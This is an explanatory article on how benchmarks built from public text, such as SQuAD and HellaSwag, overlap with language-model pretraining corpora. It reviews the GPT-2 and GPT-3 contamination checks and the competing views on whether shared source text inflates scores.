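# Benchmarks built on public sources: how held-out test sets still overlap with pretraining data

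## How a test is made from public text, and what a held-out split guarantees

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with reference answers, used to score and compare models. Many benchmarks are built from public web text, such as Wikipedia articles, how-to pages, forum threads and code repositories. Language models are also trained on web text, so a model's training data may include the article behind a test question even if the question itself has never been online. Researchers disagree about how this affects scores. Some consider the shared text harmless, some think it inflates scores, and others hold that a score means little unless one knows what the model was trained on.

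### Pretraining, splits and generalisation

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers start with random internal settings and repeatedly adjust them so that the network gets better at predicting missing or upcoming words in an enormous body of text. This first stage is called pretraining, and the text is the pretraining corpus. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned from about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, according to *Towards Fully Bilingual Deep Language Modeling* (2020). Web corpora are much bigger. C4, a filtered copy of an April 2019 snapshot of the web, holds 156 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) from 365 million pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) ranked the websites in C4 by amount of text, and Wikipedia and several newspapers were in the top 25.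 Developers often follow pretraining with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of one task.

A test is informative only if its answers are new to the model. A model that had memorised its training examples would score perfectly on them even if it could do nothing else. Machine learning researchers have long dealt with this by splitting each dataset into a training set and a test set. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the rule as "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." The part kept back for testing is the held-out split, and each question in it, with its reference answer, is a test item.

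Researchers use the held-out split to seek evidence of generalisation, meaning success on examples beyond those the model learned from. The lecture slides of ML Foundations (2021) define the minimum form of generalisation as doing about as well on new data from the same source, and treat transfer to other kinds of data or other learning problems as a separate matter.

### One SQuAD item, from article to answer

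SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is a good example of a test made from public text. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank (a measure of importance based on links) and drew 536 at random. They removed images, tables and paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. They assigned whole articles at random to three parts: 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for the final test. The development part is also held out from training, but its questions and answers are public, while those of the final test are not, so researchers who want to examine individual held-out items generally use the development part.

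Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the questions. Each worker saw one paragraph, spent about four minutes on it, asked up to five questions and highlighted the words in the paragraph that answered each one. The instructions encouraged workers to use their own words, and the web page blocked copying and pasting from the paragraph. For the held-out parts, at least two other workers independently answered every question. The finished dataset had 107,785 question-answer pairs.

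The article on steam engines was assigned to the development part. One paragraph describes the Rankine cycle, the idealised sequence of heating, expansion and condensation by which a steam engine turns heat into work. It opens with the remark that people sometimes refer to the cycle as "a practical Carnot cycle". A worker turned this remark into the question "What is the Rankine cycle sometimes called?" SQuAD's *Steam engine* page lists "practical Carnot cycle" twice and "a practical Carnot cycle" once as reference answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues use this question as an example of one that differs from the source sentence by a synonym, here "called" for "referred to". A third of the 192 questions they labelled by hand differed in this way.

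At test time the model receives the paragraph and the question and must pick out the answer. Exact match gives credit only for an answer identical to one of the references. The more common F1 score gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the model produced). If the reference is "practical Carnot cycle" and the model answers "Carnot cycle", its precision is 2/2 and its recall is 2/3, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 2/3 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8, or 80 on the usual scale of 100.

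The item has three layers with different origins: the source text, the question and the answer. Volunteers wrote the source text for Wikipedia, with no test in mind, and it had already spread beyond Wikipedia by the time SQuAD existed. TTE's *Steam Pressure Systems* (2014), a teaching handout, contains the same sentence almost word for word, so a developer who excluded Wikipedia from a corpus could still have included the sentence from another source. The question was new in 2016. The answer's wording comes from Wikipedia, but a worker chose those words as the answer to that question.

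Other benchmarks combine the layers differently. In part of *HellaSwag*, a commonsense test by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), the test-taker reads the opening of a passage from the how-to site WikiHow and chooses which of four endings comes next. The right ending is the page's own continuation, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, joined the titles and bodies of Reddit posts from January 2016 and paid workers to write SQuAD-style questions about them. Like SQuAD's questions, these are new writing about old text. In HellaSwag's WikiHow items, however, both the prompt and the right answer are source text, so any corpus that includes the WikiHow page contains the prompt followed by the right answer.

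### What the split guarantees

A held-out split guarantees that no test item is in the dataset's own training set. SQuAD's split guarantees slightly more because Rajpurkar and colleagues divided the data by article, so the fine-tuning data contains no passages from held-out articles, such as the one on the steam engine.

A held-out split ensures that the training and test parts of a dataset have no item in common. This holds whether a model's pretraining corpus contains all, half or none of the source articles behind the test items, and even if it contains a complete copy of the test set. Source overlap means that the pretraining corpus contains a test item's source text. Item contamination means that the item itself, with its question and usually its answer, is in the model's training data.

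This gap did not matter much when models learned only from T. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the designer of an evaluation then usually specified both the training and the test set, and could vouch for how the two were related. Now the designer chooses H and the model's developer chooses P, often without publishing it. The paper gives SQuAD as its example of held-out items that still depend on public Wikipedia data.

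BERT on SQuAD is a simple case. Researchers fine-tuned BERT, which had been pretrained on Wikipedia, on SQuAD's training questions and submitted it to SQuAD's leaderboard. This broke no rules and left the split intact. BERT's pretraining data very probably included the sentence about the Rankine cycle, which was in Wikipedia by 2016, two years before BERT came out. Outsiders cannot be certain because, as *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) notes, BERT's developers reported neither which version of Wikipedia they used nor how they processed it. For most later models, outsiders know even less. Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024, and judged that nine came with enough information to put overlap in context. Four of the nine had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published some analysis of their own.

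Keeping the test questions secret does not rule out overlap with pretraining data either. SQuAD's final test set has never been public, and competitors upload their models to be scored. This is a sensible precaution against item contamination, but the Wikipedia articles on which the questions are based are still public.

One might hope to detect the effect of source overlap by writing a second test and seeing whether scores fall. Miller and colleagues did write a second SQuAD, for a different purpose, and their reasoning shows why it cannot settle this point. Let L be a model's average error, S the original test and D the whole population of possible questions from which S is a sample. A new test S′ comes from a population D′, which may or may not be the same as D. The change in error then splits into three parts:

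L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the bias introduced when researchers repeatedly use the same test to choose among models. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of moving to a different kind of data. The third is random variation from drawing the new sample, and is usually small. To isolate the adaptivity gap, Miller and colleagues drew 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000, followed nearly the same procedure as the original, and ran more than 100 leaderboard models on the 7,938 new questions. Scores differed from the old ones by 1.5 F1 points on average, and they found no evidence of an adaptivity gap after years of competition on the original test.

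That is reassuring about the holdout method, but it doesn't measure source overlap, because the text of the new articles also came from Wikipedia as it stood around June 2016. If pretraining on Wikipedia helps a model answer questions about Wikipedia, it raises both test scores by about the same amount, and subtracting one score from the other removes the effect from all three brackets.

### Contamination in the literature

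Researchers define contamination in several ways, and these definitions classify source overlap differently. Dodge and colleagues define benchmark contamination as the extent to which training or test datasets appear in a pretraining corpus. This can happen because the dataset's makers built it from text already on the web, or because somebody later uploaded the finished dataset, for instance to a code repository. In *input-and-label contamination*, the corpus contains both the task's inputs and their correct outputs. They argue that this leaves no valid split and makes the test set unsuitable. In *input contamination*, the corpus contains the text that the model receives at test time, but not the label.

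Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation (GPT-3's developers had instead counted shared runs of 8 to 13 words). For tasks where the model must write a text, between 1.87% and 24.88% of the reference texts appeared in C4, depending on the dataset. For XSum, a test of one-sentence news summaries, the figure was 15.49%. They saw no input-and-label contamination from uploaded copies of datasets, so the answers had entered the corpus only through source overlap, that is, through the web text from which people had made the datasets.

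The highest and lowest rates of input contamination in the study both come from QNLI, a dataset in which a model must decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the test sentences and 1.8% of the questions. This gap is to be expected, because the source text is old and widely copied, while the questions hardly exist outside the dataset. The 53.6% is probably an undercount of source overlap, since exact matching would miss a sentence with even one edit.

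Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, sort by the kind of material a model has met:

- *Guideline contamination* involves the instructions given to the people who annotated the dataset. These often include worked examples, and are often public even when the data is not. Rajpurkar and colleagues' paper, for one, reproduces the screen that SQuAD's workers saw.
- *Raw text contamination* involves the original text, before anyone annotated it. Datasets based on Wikipedia are the authors' main example.
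- *Annotation contamination* involves the labels. If they come from the evaluation split, the authors regard the experiment as completely invalid. If they come only from the training or development part, comparisons with other models developed on those parts survive, but nobody can claim that the model did the task with no examples or only a few.

Source overlap is the same as raw text contamination in this second scheme. In Dodge and colleagues' scheme, it is usually input contamination, and sometimes more than that.

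| What the pretraining corpus contains | Dodge and colleagues | Sainz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The Wikipedia article behind a SQuAD item | Input | Raw text |
| The WikiHow page behind a HellaSwag item | Input and label | Raw text, arguably annotation too |
| A copy of the dataset with its answers | Input and label | Annotation |
| The instructions to annotators | No category | Guideline |

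The HellaSwag row is awkward because its raw text and label are the same words. Sainz and colleagues describe a similar case in MultiCoNER 2, where the task is to find the names of people, places and so on in Wikipedia text. The annotations come partly from Wikipedia's own links, so training on Wikipedia with its link markup exposes a model to where many of the names begin and end. SQuAD is a milder case. Its answers appear in the source text, but nothing there marks "practical Carnot cycle" as the answer to a question, and the model gets the paragraph at test time anyway.

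### Four claims a score might support

Suppose, then, that the split is sound and no copy of the test has leaked. There is still the matter of what a high score is evidence of. Psychologists and machine learning researchers call this construct validity: whether a test measures what its users say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that where construct validity is low a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. For a test made from public text, a good score might support any of four claims about a model:

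1. It can answer new questions about text that it has already read.
2. It can answer questions about text that it has not read, from a source that it knows, such as a Wikipedia article written after pretraining ended.
3. It can answer questions about text from a source that it does not know.
4. It can do a new kind of task, beyond the kind it was trained on.

For a model pretrained on Wikipedia, a SQuAD score directly supports only a claim about how well the model answers questions on text it was trained on. Broader claims about the model may well be true, but they need further evidence or an argument that pretraining on the text made no difference to the score.

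The claims should be kept separate because models score lower when the source changes. Besides their second Wikipedia test, Miller and colleagues built SQuAD-style tests from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They kept the workers' instructions, interface and inflation-adjusted pay the same, so little except the source text differed. Models scored on average 3.8 F1 points lower on the newspaper articles, 14.0 lower on Reddit and 17.4 lower on the reviews. The graduate students and postdocs among the authors also answered about a thousand questions on each test, and their average scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. So the new questions were not much harder for people, and the models' success on Wikipedia text only partly carried over to other sources.

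Which claim a test bears on depends on the model as well as the test. The New York Times was an unfamiliar source for BERT, which was pretrained on books and Wikipedia. But it is among the best-represented websites in C4, so for a model pretrained on C4, the same questions come from a familiar source, and perhaps from articles in its pretraining data. HellaSwag has the same ambiguity. Half of its test items come from topic categories absent from its training part, which Zellers and colleagues call "zero-shot" categories and intend as a check on generalisation to new situations. The largest version of BERT got 49.7% right on familiar categories and 45.0% on the new ones, while people stayed above 95% on both. These categories are new relative to HellaSwag's training part, but if a model's web corpus includes WikiHow, the same items are about pages in its pretraining data.

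A dataset cannot record whether a particular model has read its source text, however careful its makers are, because that depends on the model's pretraining corpus. The HellaSwag entry printed in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) has fields for the item's source, its split and whether its category is familiar, all of which describe the dataset. The same paper trains a model on many tasks and keeps HellaSwag for evaluation only, as a claim about generalizing to new kinds of task requires. But the source text may still be in the pretraining data, so a model that was never trained to choose the right ending may already have read it.

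## The view that shared source text is harmless background

Many developers consider source overlap a minor problem. They reason that a model pretrained on an article has gained some background knowledge but must still work out the answer to a question written after the article went online. The standard version of this view comes from two OpenAI papers, one on GPT-2 in 2019 and the other on GPT-3 in 2020. Both models are obsolete, but developers of new models still run versions of the papers' overlap checks and defend their scores in similar terms.

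### GPT-2 and the eight-word check

OpenAI tested GPT-2 on reading comprehension, translation and other tasks without fine-tuning it for any of them. The announcement, *Better language models*, stressed that GPT-2 had not trained on data specific to those tasks. All its abilities came from pretraining, so its developers had good reason to ask what the pretraining corpus contained.

The WebText corpus held the text of about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to before the end of 2017. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues report that they removed every Wikipedia page because many test sets draw on Wikipedia, and the overlap could have complicated their analysis.

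They then measured the remaining overlap. They lower-cased the texts, removed punctuation, and stored WebText's 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive words) in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a stored entry but occasionally gives a false match. They kept the rate of false matches below one in 100 million. They then calculated the share of each test set's 8-grams that also occurred in WebText.

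The GPT-2 paper measured how much WebText, the model's training data, overlapped with six language-modelling test sets, which score a model on how well it predicts running text. On average, 3.2% of the test 8-grams appeared in WebText, while 5.9% appeared in the datasets' own training parts. The One Billion Word Benchmark shared 13.2% of its test 8-grams with its own training part and only 3.75% with WebText. The test part of WikiText-103 has 60 articles, one of which was also in the training part. Researchers already accepted these splits, so if WebText overlapped with the tests less than the official training data did, it was hard to see why GPT-2's scores deserved special suspicion.

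The averages slightly understate the problem, though. WikiText-2 and text8 overlapped more with WebText than with their own training sets. Both consist of Wikipedia text, which Radford and colleagues had tried to exclude from WebText, but some presumably got in through copies on other sites. Many of the matches they inspected across the six sets were common phrases, but many others were longer duplicated passages.

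For reading comprehension they used CoQA, a set of conversations about short passages. To build it, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) paired crowd workers. One asked questions about a passage, and the other highlighted the relevant words and edited them into a natural answer. The development set has 100 passages from each of five domains, including Wikipedia articles and CNN news stories. One passage printed in the paper comes from a report on Virginia's 2013 election for governor. The first question asks what the candidates are running for, and the second is "Where?" The report was several years old when the workers wrote these questions.

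At test time, GPT-2 received a CoQA passage, the conversation so far and the next question. It scored 55 on the development set in F1, the word-overlap measure that SQuAD also uses. About 15% of the documents in the news domain were also in WebText, and the model scored about 3 F1 points higher on those documents. The overlap was limited to source text, because CoQA was released after WebText's cutoff date for links and so none of its questions or answers were in WebText.

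To see how much this could have raised the reported score, suppose that the model scores x on unfamiliar news documents and x + 3 on familiar ones. Its average for the news domain is then

0.85x + 0.15(x + 3) = x + 0.15 × 3 = x + 0.45

News is one of five domains, so if no other domain overlapped, the effect on the whole test would be 0.45 ÷ 5 = 0.09 points. Radford and colleagues measured a gain of about 0.5 to 1.0 F1 across the domains, so overlap must have been more common or more helpful in some of the others. Overlap still accounts for at most about one of the 55 F1 points.

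However, the gain in the news domain is small mainly because so few documents overlapped. If all the news documents were in the corpus and the effect per document stayed the same, the domain's score would rise by the full 3 points. That estimate is uncertain, because it comes from only 15 passages (15% of 100) with about 15 questions each, and those passages may have been easier for an unrelated reason, such as covering well-known events.

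LAMBADA asks a model to predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 did better on items that overlapped heavily with its training data, but only about 1 item in 200 overlapped significantly. When Radford and colleagues removed every item with any overlap, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. They concluded that overlap gave "a small but consistent benefit to reported results".

### GPT-3 and the background-information argument

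GPT-3 was about 100 times larger than GPT-2, and its developers put Wikipedia back into the training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a corpus of mostly filtered web pages, with books and English Wikipedia added. The developers considered Wikipedia high-quality text and trained on it 3.4 times over, but used less than half of the filtered web pages.

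"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes an attempt to remove test overlap before training. The researchers' program searched for 13-word runs that the corpus shared with any test, and cut out each run along with the text around it. But a bug made the program miss some overlaps, particularly in long documents such as books, and by the time the researchers noticed, retraining would have cost too much, so they measured the effect of the overlap instead. They flagged a test item if it shared a run of N words with any training document, with N between 8 and 13 for most tests, depending on the length of the items. Then they compared the model's score on the whole test with its score on the unflagged items. A lower score on the unflagged items would suggest that overlap had inflated the result.

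The table gives some of the figures from Brown and colleagues. The first four tests use F1 scores, the next three use accuracy, and the last uses BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Test | Items flagged | Score on flagged items | Score on clean items | Number of clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 99% | 44.3 | 54.1 | 38 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 94% | 69.9 | 68.4 | 737 |
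| DROP | 93% | 37.0 | 29.5 | 638 |
| CoQA | 64% | 85.3 | 87.1 | 2,876 |
| BoolQ | 60% | 75.8 | 76.3 | 1,315 |
| LAMBADA | 43% | 86.9 | 86.0 | 2,944 |
| PIQA | 29% | 89.9 | 79.3 | 1,312 |
| German to English | 25% | 47.4 | 40.8 | 2,260 |

The results in the first three rows led to the background-information argument. All three tests supply a passage and ask questions about it. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) explains that in QuAC, one worker plays a student who asks about a hidden Wikipedia passage, and another plays a teacher who replies with short excerpts from it. SQuAD 2.0 adds unanswerable questions to the original SQuAD, and DROP's questions call for simple reasoning with numbers. Over 90% of the items in each test were flagged, so the clean subsets were too small or too unusual to be of much use. The score on QuAC's 38 clean items was 10 points higher than the score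 on the flagged ones.

Brown and colleagues therefore checked the matches by hand. In every case they inspected, the training document contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. They concluded that the model "gains only background information" from such a document and cannot memorise the answer to a particular question. They wrote that seeing a DROP passage without its questions and answers "does not meaningfully constitute cheating".

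DROP fits their view least well, because the score on its clean items was 7.5 points lower than on the flagged ones. They thought a slight difference in distribution between the few clean items and the rest was a more likely explanation than familiarity with the flagged items. That is plausible with so few clean items, but they offered no separate evidence for it. Their case for these three tests rests almost entirely on the inspection and the reasoning rather than on the scores.

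#### PIQA and the translation test

The result on PIQA, a test of common sense about the physical world, was harder to dismiss. GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean subset than on the whole test. OpenAI had assembled its training corpus before PIQA came out, and the test labels are hidden, so a leaked copy of the test could not be the cause. But the crowd workers who wrote PIQA had drawn on web pages, some of which were in the corpus.

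The model might have memorised the web pages, or the items that workers copied from them might be easier. Brown and colleagues thought the second explanation more likely, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. They said they could not prove this, and marked the PIQA score with an asterisk.

Later results do not settle whether memory or easier items explain the PIQA result. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared Llama models of different sizes and found that, on most of its tests, larger models gained more from a given amount of overlap. If memory explained the PIQA result, one might expect the gain to grow with size there too. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, estimates the gain on PIQA at 8.5, 7.9 and 8.1 points for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. These similar gains could mean that the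 overlapping items are easier, or that even the smallest of the three models could remember the source pages.

In the German-English translation test, Brown and colleagues flagged a quarter of the items and put the total effect at 1 to 2 BLEU. The flagged items they inspected matched the corpus in one language only, mostly in snippets about news events, so the model had not seen these sentences paired with their translations.

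The argument that shared source text is harmless is weaker for translation than for reading comprehension. When the task is to translate into English, an English match may be part of the reference answer, and 93% of the words in GPT-3's corpus were English. The gap between flagged and clean items was larger for translation into English (6.6 BLEU) than into German (2.7). But the model did slightly worse on flagged items when translating from Romanian or French into English, so copying is not an obvious explanation for the German result.

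### Why a familiar passage might not help

The reasoning behind the defence is easier to assess if one writes down what pretraining changes and what the test scores. Let s be a source text with words s₁, s₂, … sₙ. A model like GPT-3 learns by predicting each word from those before it, so pretraining on s raises the probability

p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁ … sₙ₋₁)

A reading-comprehension test depends on p(a | s, q), the probability of the answer a given the passage s and a question q. The question is not part of the passage, and nothing in the training text links q to a, so the model cannot have stored that link, even if it can recite the whole article.

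Moreover, the source text s is already in the prompt. A person who answers questions with the article open gains little from having memorised it, and the same may hold for a model. After looking at GPT-2's answers on CoQA, Radford and colleagues suspected that it often used simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. A model that works this way takes its answers from the passage in the prompt, so having seen the passage before should make little difference.

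Scores on the other tests gave this reasoning some support. A quarter of GPT-3's benchmarks had more than half their items flagged, yet most scores barely changed on the clean subset, and tests with more overlap did not show larger drops. OpenAI ran CoQA on both GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2 scored about 3 F1 points higher on familiar news documents, but GPT-3 scored 1.8 points lower on the flagged items, which made up 64% of the development set. If familiar passages gave a large and reliable advantage, both models would probably have done better on them.

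Brown and colleagues acknowledged that an easier clean subset could hide a real effect of memorisation, as it could in any comparison of this kind. They thought it unlikely that such biases would cancel the effect so closely in so many tests. They also saw similar shifts in score in small models, which probably memorise little.

Several later checks found the same result for tests that supply the passage. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on how to choose pretraining data, flagged large parts of SQuAD and BoolQ for overlap. BoolQ's yes-or-no questions also come with a passage. The project's model did slightly better on the items with less overlap. The Llama 3 team looked harder for an effect by choosing, for each test, the overlap threshold that gave the largest significant gain. They still found no significant gain on SQuAD, although they noted that matching longer runs of words might give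 a better estimate.

QuAC and BoolQ are exceptions in the Llama 3 results. The estimated gains were 2.4, 11.0 and 6.4 points on QuAC for the three model sizes, and about 4 points on BoolQ. But the team had flagged 99% of QuAC and 96% of BoolQ, so these estimates depend on few clean items, just as the opposite result for GPT-3 depended on 38. *HRM-Text* (2026), a paper on more efficient pretraining, also examined overlap in DROP. For the larger of its two models, overlap had a statistically significant effect on DROP when the developers matched runs of 13 tokens, but not runs of 20. The model scored 81.1 on the 5,904 items with no overlap, so familiar text cannot account for most of its success.

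*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) still uses this argument, describing its matches with BoolQ, the science test SciQ and the exam-style test MMLU as "passage-side surface overlap rather than answer leakage". Its authors also deleted every row of training data that shared a 13-gram with their tests and trained new models on what was left, so they did not rely on the argument alone.

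*RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, defends this view by comparing models to human researchers, who may have come across a paper without understanding it. It adds that even GPT-5 reached only 68.2% on its main measure and that newer models did not always beat older ones. The analogy is fair, but the scores give it little support, because a model can fall well short of full marks and still owe a few of its points to familiar text.

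### Where the source text is the answer

The main objection to the defence comes from GPT-3's own results. Brown and colleagues intended to report scores on four language-modelling tests made from Wikipedia and on the Children's Book Test, which asks a model to fill in a missing word in a passage from a children's book. They withheld the scores because almost all of this material was in the training corpus, explaining that they could not reliably extract a clean subset.

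Brown and colleagues reported a score for QuAC but not for the Wikipedia language-modelling benchmarks, though they could hardly extract a clean subset from either. The background-information argument explains the difference, since it applies to QuAC but not to language modelling. The usual measure in language modelling is perplexity, which for a text s of n words is p(s) raised to the power −1/n, where p(s) is the probability the model assigns to the text. Pretraining on s raises p(s) and so lowers the perplexity, which counts as a better score. There is no separate question or answer, so a model that had memorised the article would score almost perfectly without being any better at predicting unfamiliar text. For their main language-modelling result, Brown and colleagues instead used the Penn Treebank, which is older than the modern web.

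The objection extends to any test whose reference answer is source text left out of the prompt. In HellaSwag's WikiHow items, the model has to favour the page's actual continuation, so the score depends on p(ending | opening), which is the product of consecutive factors in p(s). Dodge and colleagues likewise argue that when a task requires writing text, such as a summary, a model can learn to copy the target text instead of doing the task if that text is in the corpus.

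The evidence on HellaSwag looks quite different from that on SQuAD. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's previous generation of models, reports signs of a boost from overlap on only two tests, HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU, and the 70-billion-parameter model seemed to benefit more than the 7-billion one. For Llama 3, the estimated gain on HellaSwag was about 14 points at every size. *Gaperon* (2025), the paper on a family of French and English models, reports that another model, OLMo-2-1B, scored 4.3 points higher on items with exact matches in its training data. Some of these gaps may reflect easier items, as with PIQA, but the background-information argument is no reason to dismiss them.

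Even when the source text contains a test's answers, overlap may have little effect on scores. LAMBADA's missing words are part of its source text, and Brown and colleagues found substantial genuine overlap with GPT-3's training data, yet the model scored only 0.9 points higher on flagged items than on clean ones. They had used a fill-in-the-blank format that ruled out the simplest kind of recitation, but the gap was still only 1.3 points without the blanks. Having the answer in the corpus makes copying possible, but the passage may appear too rarely for a model to memorize it, or the model may be able to predict the word anyway.

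The defence therefore applies to tests that supply the source passage and score the model on something people added later, such as SQuAD, QuAC, DROP, CoQA and BoolQ. Even for these tests, it rules out only memorised answers. Familiar text might still be easier to interpret, which could explain the 3-point gap on CoQA, but only experiments that control what a model sees in pretraining can separate this effect from the effect of easier passages. The defence does not apply to language modelling, the WikiHow part of HellaSwag, or summarisation tests whose reference summaries are online. PIQA is an intermediate case because its items combine new writing with text copied from web pages that the model is not shown at test time.

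The view also does not apply to closed-book question answering, because this format tests whether the model has learned the background information. The model receives a question and no passage, so even if the questions are as new as SQuAD's, it has to get the facts from its training. GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in the trivia test TriviaQA this way, and 29.9% of those in Natural Questions, many of which require fine details from Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues took the steady rise in scores with model size as a sign that larger models absorb more knowledge.

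## The view that shared source text inflates scores

Other researchers think a test made from text in the pretraining corpus tends to overstate what a model can do, even if the test's questions have never been online. They point out that source overlap violates the statistical assumption that makes a held-out test informative.

### Why test cases must be independent of the model

In the textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) writes L(h) for the expected error of a trained model h on new cases. Nobody can observe L(h) directly, so researchers estimate it by averaging the model's errors on a sample. The training data give a bad estimate because a model that has memorised them makes no errors on them.

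A held-out case avoids this problem because it had no influence on h. Swapping it for a fresh case from the same population would not change h, so on average it would not change the error either. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that holdout estimates are valid because the predictor is independent of the holdout set. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), a blog post about the same work, adds that the score is accurate only under that condition. Both address the problem of researchers adjusting their models after seeing test scores. The argument about source text applies the same condition to pretraining.

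Let P be the pretraining corpus, and let a test item consist of a source text s, a question q and an answer a. The probability of drawing a particular item is

p(s, q, a) = p(s) × p(q, a | s)

When a worker writes a new question about an old article s, only the question is new. The article was already in the pretraining data P, and the model h depends on everything in P. This item is therefore not interchangeable with a new question about an article s′ that is not in P. To exchange the articles' roles, the developers would have had to train on s′ instead of s, which would have produced a different model.

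The size of the resulting bias is easy to write down. Let L_read be the model's expected error on new questions about texts in P, and L_unread its expected error on equally hard questions about texts outside P. If a fraction r of the test items have their source text in P, the expected test error is

r × L_read + (1 − r) × L_unread = L_unread − r × Δ, where Δ = L_unread − L_read

A researcher who wants to know how well the model does on text it hasn't read gets an error that is too low by r × Δ. If 90% of the items overlap (r = 0.9) and having read the text is worth 3 points (Δ = 3), the score is 2.7 points too high. The score is not biased if the researcher only wants to know about text the model has read.

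The first rule in Camacho's *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) is that test data must be independent of training data. Otherwise, Camacho warns, a model appears to perform better than it does, because some patterns hold in both sets but not in the wider population. In genetics, for example, researchers have built and tested models mainly on people of European ancestry, so testing cannot show how well the models work for anyone else. Camacho also notes that splitting a dataset makes the test part independent only of later processing. SQuAD's split likewise makes its test set independent of fine-tuning but not of pretraining.

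A test set can fail completely because of text it shares with the training data, even if no item is copied. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a split in which no family of examples was on both sides and none of the 114,321 evaluation rows appeared word for word in the training part. But every evaluation row used a phrase that also occurred in training, and that phrase indicated the label. This is an extreme case, because a Wikipedia paragraph reveals the answer to a SQuAD question much less directly.

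### Three routes from source text to a higher score

Dependence alone does not explain how a model would benefit. There are three plausible routes:

1. The source states the answer. For example, release notes for the web framework Django name a parameter that a coding task requires but does not spell out.
2. The source makes the right continuation familiar. The WikiHow page behind a HellaSwag item contains the correct ending straight after the opening.
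3. The source holds other versions of the same task. A code corpus contains a function that flattens a nested list, and so does the answer to a test exercise.

The Django example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of a test built from public code repositories. GPT-5.2 correctly wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was probably introduced around Django 4.1. The release notes, though not a copy of the test item, supply a detail that a programmer working only from the task description would have had to guess.

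A model may also benefit from having read a lot of text from a source, even if it never read the particular page. The clearest attempt to test this, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), concerns forecasting rather than language. They tested 13 forecasting methods on data from 2026, after the release of every pretrained model in the study, so none of the models could have memorised the answers. Google's TimesFM models had trained largely on counts of Wikipedia page views. On weekly page views, the newest TimesFM model had an error 28% lower than the best classical method. On electricity data a classical method was the most accurate, and on exchange rates no method reliably beat a naive forecast.

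The 28% figure overstates the effect of familiarity, because Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Amazon, did almost as well on the same series (an error of 1.106, against 1.073 for TimesFM). Comparing the two model families is more informative because it holds the difficulty of the series fixed. TimesFM models ranked about half a place above Chronos models on Wikipedia data and less than a tenth of a place above them elsewhere. This difference would be expected if familiarity with a source helps, but it is modest, and the families also differ in design.

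Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) give the list-flattening example in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. One exercise in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. The researchers found a training example that does the same job with a function that calls itself. The two examples share little wording, but a model that has learned to solve one can solve the other. The researchers call such an example a semantic duplicate, and they have run fine-tuning experiments on how far the gains from training on duplicates spread. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, raise a similar concern about paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions, any of which might lead a model to the answer even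 after a developer has deleted the original question.

Part of the background-information defence does not apply to this last route. A source passage on its own may not link a new question to its answer, but a web corpus also contains quizzes, study guides and forum threads about the same subjects, and one of them may include a question about other names for the Rankine cycle.

### Why overlap may grow

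Spiesberger and colleagues point out that training corpora have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, and expect them to include more test material unless developers filter in proportion. For tests made from Wikipedia, r was probably close to 1 by the time of BERT, so it has little room to rise. Corpus growth has more effect on tests made from obscure sources, and on the number of copies and variants of each text.

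Many developers now also use language models to rephrase existing documents as extra training data, which can turn one copy of a text into several semantic duplicates. Some also give extra weight to widely copied pages. The *Gaperon* team, for example, used an English web corpus whose makers had removed near-duplicates, about 80% of the data. The team then sampled the remaining documents more often if they had originally had more copies. This presumably gives more weight to popular articles, which benchmark makers often choose.

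The usual safeguards do little to keep shared source text out of pretraining data. Some benchmark makers put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find and delete them. But Zhang and colleagues note that a test's source texts usually carry no such string, so a developer who deletes every marked file will still keep the articles the test was built from.

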